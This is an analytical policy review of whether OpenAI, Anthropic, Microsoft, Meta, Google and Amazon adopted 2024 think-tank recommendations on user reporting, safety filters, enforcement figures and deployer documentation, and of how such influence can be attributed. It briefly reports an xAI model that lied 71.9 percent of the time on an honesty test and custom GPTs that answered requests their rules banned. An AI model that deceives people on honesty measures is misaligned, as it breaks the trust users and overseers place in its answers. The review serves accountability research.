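A company can also weaken a rule without editing it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, for any model in that class. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later the company released a model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who recounts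 both cases, works with the Midas Project and is critical of the companies. Comparing the texts would show no change in either case, so the reviewer should log a company's stated interpretation of a rule, with its date, as if it were an amendment.

### The letter and the intent

Sometimes a company does what a document requires and its critics are still dissatisfied. In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general that allowed it to restructure. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new for-profit company. One term required the foundation to add, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board. A year later, critics of OpenAI published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company on its obligations under the agreement and the law. Their verdict on the foundation's control of the company was "Met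 the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent".

On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. Christiano and Zico Kolter are now the only two of its 11 directors who don't sit on both boards. Two directors appointed in July, both from finance, joined both boards. The requirement itself counts as "adopted in full".

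The critics are right that two directors out of 11 cannot outvote the other nine. But an attorney general who wanted an independent majority could have asked for one, and the term required only one more director. So the "intent" they say OpenAI failed to meet is partly their own. They also write that the appointment came "at the last minute" and looked like a public-relations move, but it was made six weeks early, and no document they cite establishes the motive. A reviewer could instead report that the requirement is met and that nine of 11 directors still serve on both boards, and let readers decide how much the overlap matters.

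The *OpenAI Report Card* also doesn't separate changes made before the agreement from those made after it. Its safety summary states that OpenAI has dissolved four internal safety systems since removing safety from its mission during the restructuring. The more detailed text below spreads the closures over roughly two years, so at least some of them must have come before the agreement. Those earlier closures may be good evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but they can't show what the company did in the year after it signed.

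Reviewers can avoid most arguments about a developer's intent by writing the purpose into the recommendation. The Center for American Progress did this in February 2024 when it asked for reporting to be "as frictionless as possible". A developer that puts its reporting form where few users will find it has not met that recommendation as written.

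## Which of the 2024 recommendations have the six developers adopted by the end of 2026?

By late 2026 none of the six developers was known to have adopted any of the four priorities in full. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each adopted at least two of them in part. Google and Amazon cannot be judged, because the evidence below does not include their current policies.

The quality of the evidence varies. OpenAI's usage policies took effect on November 20, 2026, and Anthropic's on November 12, according to ConductAtlas. The evidence for Microsoft is older. It comes from a July 2025 copy of the company's code of conduct for AI customers (version 2.0, dated April 1, 2025), which Microsoft may have revised since. Much of the evidence for Meta comes from ConductAtlas' record of changes to one contract between July and October 2026.

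The baseline is January 2024 for the first three priorities and September 2024 for documentation, which the Center for American Progress had not recommended before then. "Not checked" means there is no evidence either way, so it doesn't count against the company, whereas "not found" might.

| Developer | Priority | Verdict | Evidence | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End-user reporting | Adopted in part | ChatGPT users can report a safety concern; deployers "should" accept reports | Help page undated; deployer guide August 24, 2026 |
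| OpenAI | Safety tooling | Adopted in part | Automatic checks for biological and chemical risks; general filter optional | August 24 and November 23, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Transparency reporting | Adopted in part | Child-safety totals and case reports; no total for bans | January–June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Documentation | Adopted in part | New guides on separate topics; no single guide found | March to November 2026 |
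| Anthropic | End-user reporting | Partly in place already | Button and email address; usage policy puts no reporting duty on deployers | November 12, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Safety tooling | Adopted in part | Real-time safeguards in some fields; customers apply to have them adjusted | November 12, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Transparency reporting | Adopted in part | Bans and appeals every six months; no split by violation or deployer | July 23, 2026 |
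| Anthropic | Documentation | Partly in place already | Detailed rules and a support center; no single guide found | November 12, 2026 |
| Microsoft | End-user reporting | Adopted in part | Deployers must let users report abuse; no duty to forward reports | April 1, 2025 |
| Microsoft | Safety tooling | Already in place | Azure's compulsory filter in 2024; current default not checked | April 1, 2025 |
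| Microsoft | Transparency reporting | Not checked | | |
| Microsoft | Documentation | Adopted in part | One code of conduct replaced three | February 26, 2025 |
| Meta | End-user reporting | Partly in place already | Llama policies give reporting channels; policy for newer models not checked | Undated copies |
| Meta | Safety tooling | Not checked | | |
| Meta | Transparency reporting | Not checked | | |
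| Meta | Documentation | Partly met, unclear whether new | Developer use guide, listed with the Llama safety tools | September 2026 |
| Google | All four | Not checked | | |
| Amazon | All four | Not checked | | |

Excluding documentation and Microsoft's tooling, which already met the recommendation, leaves the same 17 cells as the rescoring of the September 2024 follow-up. Developers have now partly adopted six of the 17, up from one then, and have still fully adopted none. This count again treats unchecked cells as unmet, so the true figure may be higher. Part of the increase comes from better evidence, since the earlier count used only what the Center for American Progress had reported.

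Anyone filling in the empty rows could start with Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), which links to the reports that Google submitted on Gemini 2.5 and Amazon submitted on Nova Premier. It doesn't link to a report from Microsoft.

### Reporting a violation

ChatGPT users can now report an answer as well as rate it good or bad. According to OpenAI's help center, they can press the thumbs-down button, select "Safety or Legal concern" and follow the prompts. OpenAI also has a public form for reporting content, and people who use it should receive an acknowledgement. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated on May 4, adds that the company will tell them "as appropriate" whether it took action.

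Users of other companies' products have gained less. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for deployers, recommends that they give users an easy way to report problems, such as an email address or a ticket system, and have a human monitor it. These reports go to the deployer, and the usage policies don't require the deployer to pass complaints on or give users a way to contact OpenAI. OpenAI would probably score two out of five on the questions in the worked example, as it would have in September 2024.

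Microsoft's 2025 code is stricter. It requires every application built on the company's AI services to have feedback channels through which users can "report abuse or issues", and it requires deployers to respond reasonably. Microsoft's older *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* already required deployers to "establish feedback channels", but only "as appropriate for the application and circumstances". The older code is undated, but it appears to predate November 2024 because it required all customers to register, a rule Microsoft had dropped by then.

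A complaint to a deployer may still never reach the developer. Microsoft asks customers to report suspected abuse of its services, but the code does not require them to forward their users' reports.

Anthropic's policy gives an email address for reporting harmful answers and covers the end users of other companies' Claude-based products. Those companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI, but the disclosure "does not need to identify Anthropic, Claude, or the model used". In February 2024 the Center for American Progress had recommended that deployers name the model. A user who doesn't know that a shopping assistant runs on Claude has no reason to write to Anthropic, so the address will mostly help people who already know which model they are using.

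The 2024 reports left Meta's entry on reporting unresolved, though one of their references could have resolved part of it. In the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, at the web address cited in the September follow-up, Meta asks people to report violations. Its policy for Llama 3 and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* list a form for reporting risky output and an email address for reporting misuse of the model. Anyone can use these channels, but again only if they know the product runs on Llama.

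### Safety tooling

OpenAI's general content filter is still optional. Its Moderation API is free, and deployers can request moderation scores along with the model's answer, but they can also build their own filter. The guide recommends filtering but does not require it.

OpenAI has, however, added a check of its own for some of the most dangerous requests. It works as follows, according to OpenAI's documentation as of November 23, 2026:

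- OpenAI classifies each request to GPT-5 by risk.
- If a deployer's traffic repeatedly reaches a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
- If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the deployer's access to the model.

A deployer can avoid losing access for all its users by sending a *safety identifier* with each request. This scrambled version of a username or email address lets OpenAI tell end users apart without learning who they are. OpenAI can then delay a suspicious user's answers while it runs more checks, or block that user alone. The identifiers are "recommended but not required", though a deployer with many users has a strong commercial reason to send them.

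This comes close to what the Center for American Progress wanted, since the check is on by default and deployers who need fewer restrictions for work in the life sciences can apply for special access. But it covers much less, because OpenAI currently blocks identifiers over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, while the Center wanted filters against harmful content in general. The page describes the check as applying to GPT-5, although its code examples use a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI probably checks newer models too, but the wording doesn't establish that.

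The new system also conflicts with the February 2024 recommendation on appeals. OpenAI generally accepts appeals against its enforcement decisions, but according to its documentation it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". OpenAI also advises deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Someone whom the classifier wrongly blocks in another company's app may therefore remain blocked, even if OpenAI agrees that the block was a mistake.

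Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Its products include real-time safeguards that can block certain outputs. Customers doing legitimate security or biological research can apply to have these adjusted through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's policy doesn't require deployers to add a general content filter.

Microsoft appears to have still reviewed requests to modify its filter in 2025, since its code of conduct mentions customers "approved by Microsoft for modified content filtering and/or abuse monitoring". The code also requires deployers to put strong technical controls on inputs and outputs. Neither clause shows what a new customer's filter settings were in late 2026, and a reviewer would need to open an account to find out.

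### Enforcement figures

Anthropic's enforcement data is the clearest case of adoption in the table. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), a page last updated on February 27, 2025, reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. Anthropic announced these figures in its first periodic report, which came out after the think tank published its follow-up.

The number of bans fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). It rose to 1.45 million in the second half, according to the January 2026 edition, and to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, the latest figure in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

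Anthropic doesn't explain this nearly eightfold increase. In 2025 the page described bans for violating the usage policy. Since January 2026 it has also mentioned the terms of service and the policy on supported regions, so the total may include people banned only for using Claude from an unsupported region. But the figure of 1.45 million also appeared under the broader description, so the change of wording can't explain the later increase. Abuse may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it or stricter about who may have an account.

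The Center for American Progress recommended a breakdown by type of violation, which would help to answer this. Anthropic publishes a total for bans but none for warnings or temporary restrictions, and it does not separate deployers from individuals. A banned business with a million customers presumably counts as one account, the same as a banned spammer.

The appeals data is more informative. In the second half of 2024, users filed 36,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,500 bans, about 4 percent of the number of appeals. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 percent. Appeals may have become easier to win, but Anthropic may also have been banning more people by mistake.

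OpenAI doesn't publish the total number of accounts it bans. Its moderation page lists warnings, account restrictions and other penalties, but not how often OpenAI uses them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures only for government requests and child safety. OpenAI's threat reports describe individual cases. They now cover a wider range of abuse than the May 2024 report, which was about influence operations. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), the February 2026 report covered banned accounts linked to romance scams, fake law firms and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Other companies can learn from these reports what to look for, but individual cases don't show how common each kind of abuse is.

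Child safety is the only category in which both OpenAI and Anthropic publish regular totals. US companies send reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079. Anthropic's three subcategories add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unexplained on its page.

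The number of child exploitation reports OpenAI sent rose about 134-fold in two years, but the amount of content they covered rose only about 39-fold. OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Those reports covered 3,252 pieces of content, while the 2026 reports covered 126,226, slightly fewer than one each.

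Readers can learn little about deployers from any of these child-safety figures. Anthropic says its detection methods operate on its first-party services, and OpenAI's page doesn't separate ChatGPT figures from API figures. Google publishes how many child-safety reports it sends but, according to Ars Technica, not what share concern AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires certain online services to report on their content moderation. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers its responses to government orders, user notices and complaints. Anthropic's latest report covers only certain features of Claude.ai, its own chatbot, from May to December 2025. A deployer's app built on the API is a different service, so these reports don't address the gap that worried the think tank.

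### Documentation for deployers

Microsoft has come closest to a single set of rules. In February 2025 it merged its codes of conduct for generative AI, facial recognition and synthetic speech into one document, with a history of changes at the end. But deployers must still follow Microsoft's Product Terms and its separate Acceptable Use Policy, and some models have additional rules. For example, Microsoft's terms for its Foundry platform require deployers that use xAI's Grok models to follow xAI's acceptable use policy as well, which xAI can enforce directly.

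OpenAI's *Safety best practices* covers filtering, testing, human review and user reports on one page. Some of the page probably dates from before 2024, because the changelog beneath the usage policies mentions a document called "Safety Best Practices" in October 2022. The guide recommends that deployers use drop-down menus instead of free text where possible. The Center for American Progress recommended the same thing in very similar words in September 2024, and may well have taken the idea from OpenAI.

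The newer material consists of separate guides, including the page on automatic checks and the teen safety policies of March 2026. OpenAI's undated *Build with child safety in mind* recommends particular tools for detecting abuse material and advises deployers to watch for banned users who return. Each guide is useful, but deployers have to know that it exists. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* now also lists terms for advertising, merchant feeds and a ChatGPT wallet, which most deployers can ignore, though they first have to work out that these terms don't apply to them.

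Anthropic's November 2026 policy is more precise than most about when its strictest rules apply. It lists 11 high-risk areas, from credit to immigration, in which a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it. It also lists exceptions, such as general information and certain decisions wholly in favor of the person affected. Deployers can use these lists to tell whether they need a human reviewer. Anthropic also promises to email customers when it changes its commercial terms or usage policy.

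Deployers that use several developers' models still have to assemble the rules themselves. One deployer, Optro, lists its AI suppliers' policies in *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), which has entries for Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon. In May 2026 it still listed Microsoft's code under a name that Microsoft had retired 15 months earlier, though the link led to the new code. The list also links to an Amazon page on responsible AI, which is separate from Amazon's general acceptable use policy. A reviewer of Amazon should read the responsible AI page alongside the service terms that the think tank cited.

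### Meta's newer models come under different terms

In 2024 a review of Meta meant a review of Llama. Meta now also offers models under the name Muse, and the rules depend on which model a deployer uses and how it gets access. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, summarizes the differences:

- Llama models have their own licences, which differ by version.
- Muse Glimmer is an open-weight model under the unrestrictive Apache 2.0 licence, though Baseten also mentions a usage policy.
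- Muse Spark runs on Meta's servers, under the terms of the Meta Model API.

Meta also offers a downloadable model called Muse Spark Open, whose licence a reviewer would have to check separately.

The Meta Model API was called the Llama API until July 2026. ConductAtlas (2026) records that the new terms dropped a ban on companies with more than 700 million monthly users and a restriction on using multimodal models in the EU. The terms require deployers to make their end users comply, and hold deployers responsible if those users don't. The rules on prohibited uses are in a separate acceptable use policy for the API. A reviewer who reads the Llama policy, as the Center for American Progress did in 2024, would therefore no longer learn what Meta requires of a business that uses Muse Spark.

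For safety, the most important difference is that Meta can see what happens on its own servers. Under the terms in ConductAtlas' comparison, Meta may keep inputs and outputs as necessary to detect and respond to violations. But in October 2026 Meta added terms for customers who use its models through another company's cloud. According to ConductAtlas, Meta does not receive those customers' inputs or outputs. Any monitoring would then be up to the cloud company or the deployer.

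Meta has not updated all of its safety material to use the new names. In September 2026, its developer website promoted Muse on the front page but still listed its safety tools and developer use guide under "Llama Protections". The tools may also work with Muse, but a deployer would have to check.

### Minors, companions and disclosure

OpenAI's November 2026 usage policies no longer contain the ban on romantic chatbots that many products in its GPT Store violated in 2024. The policies ban sexual or violent roleplay involving minors, but they don't mention romantic companions for adults. OpenAI may have kept a rule for the GPT Store in another document, but if it hasn't, it ended its enforcement problem by dropping the rule.

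Microsoft has loosened its rule as well. The older Azure code banned chatbots that were "erotic, romantic, or used for companionship purposes". The 2025 code still bans erotic and romantic chatbots but no longer mentions companionship. A program comparing the two texts would show a change of only a few words, but that change may permit a whole type of product. Anthropic prohibits "erotic chats", but its usage policy has no general ban on companions.

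The developers now differ more on disclosure than the February report suggested. Anthropic requires customer-facing chatbots to disclose, at the start of each session or in the product's interface, that they are AI. Microsoft's 2025 code requires deployers to disclose AI-generated output, decisions and actions so that users are unlikely to mistake them for a person's. The older Azure code's list of required safeguards didn't include this duty. OpenAI's usage policies forbid deceit and impersonation but contain no general duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

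The rules on minors have become more detailed, though deployers sometimes have to look for them in separate documents. OpenAI, for example, prohibits using its services to promote unhealthy dieting or dangerous challenges to anyone under 18. Anthropic refers deployers whose products serve minors to a separate support article. Meta's Llama API terms excluded end users under 18 in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026). The August terms require the customer to be old enough to accept a contract under local law. The end-user limit could now be in the API's acceptable use policy, so it would be premature to record it as withdrawn.

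### What the recommendations did not foresee

The 2024 recommendations were about systems that produce text and images. Since then, deployers have built *agents*, systems that use a model to act through other software, such as by sending an email or filling in a form. An agent may cause harm before anyone has the chance to read its output and decide whether to act on it.

All four developers with at least one verdict now have rules for this. In April 2025, Microsoft added a section on autonomous systems that requires deployers to give people the means to monitor a system's actions and intervene. Anthropic announced policy changes on agents that August in its *Usage policy update* (2025). Its current policy makes whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for what the agent does through tools, browsers and connected systems. OpenAI's November 2026 policies prohibit automating high-stakes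 actions in areas such as housing, employment and credit without human review.

On July 8, 2026, Meta's API terms made customers responsible for the model's "Outputs". By August 5, Meta had added "Actions", defined as anything the outputs cause or the service otherwise does on the customer's behalf. Like Anthropic's rule, the change puts the responsibility on the deployer. It does not commit Meta to giving deployers a way to stop an agent or to recording what the agent did.

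Of the six developers, Anthropic has the strictest requirements for models that control physical machines. If the equipment could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to observe it and stop it at any time, and something other than the model must enforce the limits on speed, force or dose. These are default safeguards in the strict sense because they should still work when the model fails, but the deployer has to build them.

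Agents also create a problem for end-user reporting, the first of the think tank's priorities. Suppose a landlord uses an agent to rank rental applications. The landlord is the user, and the applicant who comes last never sees the conversation or a report button. Under Anthropic's policy, a qualified person must review the ranking before the landlord acts on it, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved, but not necessarily which model. To cover this case, a reporting system would have to accept complaints from people who have never used the product and can't quote the output.

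More companies also now operate between the developer and the deployer. The think tank's glossary lists a developer, a deployer and an end user, but a deployer may now reach a model through a cloud platform or a service that resells access to many models. Developers have started to restrict resellers. OpenAI requires them to get prior approval, Anthropic prohibits unauthorized resale, and Meta's autumn 2026 terms ban access through aggregators and proxies without written permission. If a complaint has to go through a deployer and a reseller to reach the developer, either of them can lose it, and none of the policies examined here requires a reseller to pass it on.

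## How can anyone tell whether a review caused a change?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have partly adopted several recommendations that the Center for American Progress, a think tank, made in February 2024, but they may have done so for other reasons. *Attribution* is the further judgement that, without the review, the developer would have made the change later, in a weaker form or not at all.

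### A change that came before the recommendation

By late January 2024, Anthropic had given users of its chatbot a better way to report a bad answer. The Center for American Progress published its report in February and described the update as "aligned with the recommendations in this report". The published recommendation can't have caused the update, which came first, though a reader could easily take the update for an early success of the report.

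Anthropic could have heard about the criticism privately. Reviewers sometimes show companies a draft, and a company may fix a problem before the criticism is published. However, neither of the think tank's reports mentions such contact, and the text suggests that the think tank may have learned from Anthropic instead, because its recommendation to build reporting into the interface uses Anthropic's new button as the example.

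An email sent to Anthropic with the draft recommendation before the company began work on the button would be good evidence of influence. An internal Anthropic document that lists the draft as a reason for adding the button would be even better. The close match between the button and the recommendation is very weak evidence, because the think tank had seen the button before it finished the report.

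Anthropic may have had other reasons. In November 2023 it had joined the Christchurch Call, an international pledge to act against terrorist and violent extremist content online. OpenAI had begun letting users report violations by its custom chatbots. Anthropic's staff may also have thought that a chatbot should have a proper report button.

### Rival explanations

Suppose another developer had added a similar button in the spring of 2024, after the report came out. The report might have prompted the change, but several other explanations would also fit the timing.

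A change that follows a review may have another cause, such as a public scandal. The Center for American Progress noted in its press release that the report came amid news of explicit deepfake images of Taylor Swift. A developer may also have copied a competitor, since Anthropic already had its button. A distributor's rules could also be responsible, such as the reporting rule for Android apps that the Center for American Progress noted in September 2024.

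Laws and legal cases can also lead developers to make changes that a review recommended. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of their moderation reports because a European law requires it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay nearly $5 billion to settle a US government case that arose partly from outside companies' abuse of its platform. A developer's lawyers could have drawn lessons from that case without reading a think tank's review.

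Customers can ask for changes as well. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index because customers wanted to know how transparent the developers' products were.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that the company had already planned the change. In September 2026, during a fierce public debate about AI safety, news broke that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that the talks had started earlier, after the head of Google DeepMind published an essay in July, although the timing of the news made them look like a response to the debate.

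These explanations don't always rule out the review's influence. A customer may ask for a safeguard after reading about it in a review, or a legislator may copy a recommendation into a bill. In either case, the review contributed to the change, but a reviewer who wants credit should be able to show each step.

### Timing and matching wording

Timing is the weakest evidence, though reviewers often rely on it. Ranking Digital Rights found that 17 of the 22 companies in its 2018 index had improved since 2017. An article published by HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from this that the index's impact was "clear". But many of these companies were presumably also rewriting their privacy policies for the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. By the same reasoning, the index would also have caused the stagnation and occasional retreat from transparency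 that the World Benchmarking Alliance reported in its *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025).

A close match between the criticism and the change is better evidence, especially if the point is obscure. Facebook lost points in the first index because its report on government requests didn't make clear which services it covered. After the researchers finalized their data, Facebook updated the report to specify that it included services such as Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to New America's *Ranking—and Improving—Digital Rights*. A new law or a general trend toward openness probably wouldn't have produced exactly that correction. Microsoft published its first figures on requests to restrict content in the same period, but that is a much more common demand, so the match is weaker evidence.

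Most of the Center for American Progress' recommendations are also common requests from others. If a developer adds a report button or publishes a count of violations, it could be responding to any of a dozen critics.

### What companies say about their reasons

Companies rarely explain why they change a policy. Stephen Casper and three colleagues measured this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on November 18, 2026. They collected 449 reports, published between March 2023 and August 2026, in which government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had tested advanced AI models. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were bad news about an identifiable model or developer and described a possible hazard of a kind that developers recognize in their own safety frameworks.

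The researchers judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk, and they looked for a company response to each. To count, a response had to be a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 findings (86 percent).

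The study's definition combines adoption and attribution, so a company that quietly fixed a problem counts the same as one that did nothing. So does a company that announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, or whose fix the researchers considered too small. The 86 percent figure is therefore not the share of findings that companies ignored. The study used only public evidence, and it rightly limits its conclusion to saying that there is little public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that others can attribute and verify.

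The other 25 findings aren't certain successes either, because a company can credit an outsider for a fix it had already planned. Still, 14 percent is a useful warning for policy reviewers, because an evaluator who finds a specific fault in a specific model is much more likely to be credited than a think tank that asks six companies for better documentation.

People may say more in private. *From Statistics to Stories* (Kogen, 2024) draws on Ranking Digital Rights' internal documents and on confidential interviews in 2018 with people from companies and 14 civil-society groups. Of the 22 companies then in Ranking Digital Rights' index, 15 had discussed their preliminary results with the index's staff, and 11 agreed to an interview. Kogen also interviewed someone from a company outside the index. Eight of the 12 corporate interviewees said outright that their companies had changed their disclosures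 to reflect what the index advocated.

The interviews are much stronger evidence than timing, because the people involved gave the reason themselves. By their own account, at least seven of the 22 ranked companies, about a third, changed something because of the index. The true share could be higher, but two-thirds would be a poor estimate, since companies that ignored the index were probably less willing to talk about it. The interviewees were also describing changes to what their companies *disclosed*, and a company can describe its data collection more clearly without collecting any less.

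Kogen concluded that the index was influencing companies but that the extent was unclear. Bommasani and colleagues later cited the study as showing "clear influence", which is a little stronger than Kogen's conclusion. The study grew out of an evaluation required by the US State Department, one of the index's funders. A funded project has an interest in showing that it works. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and it helps that an outside researcher did the interviews.

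### Internal records and comparisons

The best evidence about a single company would be its own records from the time of the decision, such as a memo that proposes the change and gives the review as the reason. The internal documents Kogen used came instead from Ranking Digital Rights, and included its proposals, reports and evaluation plans. Such records can show what the index's staff were trying to achieve, but not what persuaded a company's executives.

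Another method is to compare developers that were reviewed with developers that were not. In 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that they worked much worse for some groups than for others. Bommasani and colleagues recount that Raji and Buolamwini tested the three systems again a year later, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out. The original three had improved considerably. Microsoft's gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5. The Amazon and Kairos systems had disparities similar to those of the original three in 2017, and Amazon's misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women.

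This is good evidence that the first study made a difference, because a general improvement in the technology should have helped all five companies. But the comparison is imperfect because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving from an even worse position. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first study, so the study had some effect on it too.

Reviewers can also compare topics within one company. *Saving Face* (2020), a study of the ethics of such audits, found that Amazon's and Microsoft's systems had their smallest disparities on gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. This suggests that the audits worked, but also that companies may fix only what someone tests.

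The Center for American Progress looks less influential by the same comparison. Between 2024 and 2026, at least four of the six developers adopted rules for AI agents, which the think tank had not asked for, while none is known to have fully adopted any of its four priorities. The comparison isn't quite fair, because agents were a new kind of product that needed new rules. But it shows how much developers' policies change without prompting from this review.

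A small organization could prepare a better comparison with little extra work. When it saves the baseline, it can also save the policies of a few developers it doesn't plan to write about, and score every developer on a few safeguards it doesn't plan to recommend. If these other policies and safeguards improve just as much, the review probably wasn't the cause. But the comparison will tend to understate the review's influence, because companies can read reviews of their competitors.

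### The disclosures of 2024

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the clearest case involving AI developers. The table shows how the five kinds of evidence apply to the facts that 14 developers first disclosed in 2024.

| Evidence | What is known |
|---|---|
| Timing | The 233 new pieces of information came out during the index's own process |
| Matching wording | Companies gave them in answer to the index's 100 indicators |
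| Company's own statement | Some developers said that customers' requests had led them to take part |
| Internal records | No company's records are public |
| Comparison | Developers also scored in 2023 averaged only 1 point more than the newcomers |

Many of the disclosures first appeared in reports that the index published. Attributing these to the index is about as safe as attribution can be, because the reports wouldn't exist without it. Amazon, for example, explained that it may ask customers of Bedrock, its AI service, how they use it, and may suspend those who are unwilling or unable to comply with its terms. Requests from customers may have motivated developers to take part, but the disclosures were answers to the index's questions.

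The case is slightly weaker for documents that companies published themselves. AI21 Labs released its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. The index very likely prompted this, since the model was already more than six months old, but AI21 Labs may already have been preparing a card.

For facts that companies had made public before they submitted their 2024 reports, there is little evidence beyond timing that a review prompted the disclosure. The White House and the G7 had also promoted codes of conduct under which developers would publish transparency reports. The one-point gap between the six newcomers and the eight developers scored in 2023 does not suggest that being scored had made companies more open. But the comparison is rough, because three of the six newcomers had released their model weights, against three of the other eight, and developers that released weights tended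 to score higher.

The index therefore caused disclosures, though a disclosure can be a very small change. The developer Writer, for example, revealed that training its model had emitted the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but revealing this did not reduce those emissions.

### Influence on people other than developers

A review can also matter without changing any company, by informing officials, journalists, campaigners or buyers. Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Theory of Change* describes its index as both a roadmap for companies and a tool others can use to pressure them.

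The evidence for this is mixed. One civil-society group told Kogen that the index had made the group's advice to companies, or its "threat", more credible. Five of the 14 groups were using the data as evidence against companies or expected to. But seven thought the index highly relevant and had used it only superficially, apparently because each edition contained more than 10,000 separate data points. Several wanted the index's staff to pick out the best stories for them. Kogen did not interview journalists or track press coverage, so the study can't show how much the index influenced the news.

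Buyers may have more power than campaigners, because a developer can lose a sale. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that governments, which also buy AI, could make transparency a condition of their contracts. Officials sometimes use outside findings in policy. The Belfer Center study found records of this for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

In February 2024 the Center for American Progress gave its new report to NIST, the US standards agency, along with comments on the agency's planned guidance for generative AI. It submitted the report again in September. NIST therefore received the argument, but the submissions are not evidence that it acted on it.

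Reviewers can claim to have "informed the debate" even if every company ignored their review. The claim is more convincing if they decided beforehand whom to inform and what those people should do with the information. The Center for American Progress did this when it asked NIST in September to cover third-party safety in its guidance on misuse. Anyone can compare NIST's draft with the later text, but if NIST made the change, other commenters may have asked for the same thing.

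## How can outsiders test whether practice matches the published policy?

OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024. Anyone could publish a customized version of ChatGPT there, called a GPT, but OpenAI banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". Users broke the rule within two days, with bots such as "Korean Girlfriend" and "Virtual Sweetheart", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI struggles to keep virtual romance in check*. Rizwan (2024), in *OpenAIs Rules Breached*, counted at least eight such bots in a search for "girlfriend".

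A one-word search of the store was enough to show that OpenAI's ban wasn't working, but a reviewer who read only the policy would have given the company full credit for the ban. Outsiders can also test a product with requests that the policy forbids, report a violation and time the reply, check whether chatbots disclose that they are AI, and read the developer's enforcement figures.

### Searching a store for banned products

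Violations of OpenAI's ban could lead to warnings, limits on sharing or exclusion from the store (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). OpenAI told the journalist Noor Al-Sibai that it removed violating GPTs "as we see them", but Al-Sibai could still find many. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, published in May 2024, reported that the same search for "girlfriend" still turned up violating GPTs.

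The largest test came later, in *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". They sent five plain requests to each of 782 GPTs and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the answers against a more detailed version of OpenAI's rules. A GPT failed if any of its answers broke these rules. In all, 459 GPTs (58.7 percent) failed, including 98 percent of the romantic ones, about two-thirds of the academic ones and 7.4 percent of the cybersecurity ones. The model fees were about $10.

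The researchers compared the automated judge's verdicts with a person's on 40 answers, and the two nearly always agreed. They had also planned to use indirect requests, such as ones framed as fiction, but dropped them because three people who scored the same answers to these requests agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

The 98 percent figure is probably a little too high. OpenAI banned GPTs *dedicated* to romance, but the researchers also failed GPTs for a single romantic answer, and their search terms included "relationship", which could turn up advice bots. The academic result is harder to interpret because OpenAI's rule told users not to "misuse the platform to engage in academic dishonesty", and a GPT that writes an essay on request hasn't clearly broken it. The researchers could repeat the requests for 382 of the GPTs that failed, and ordinary ChatGPT running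 GPT-4 also failed in 348 of those cases, which stricter review of the store would not have fixed.

Because OpenAI has dropped the romance ban from its usage policies, a GPT that failed this test might pass today without having changed.

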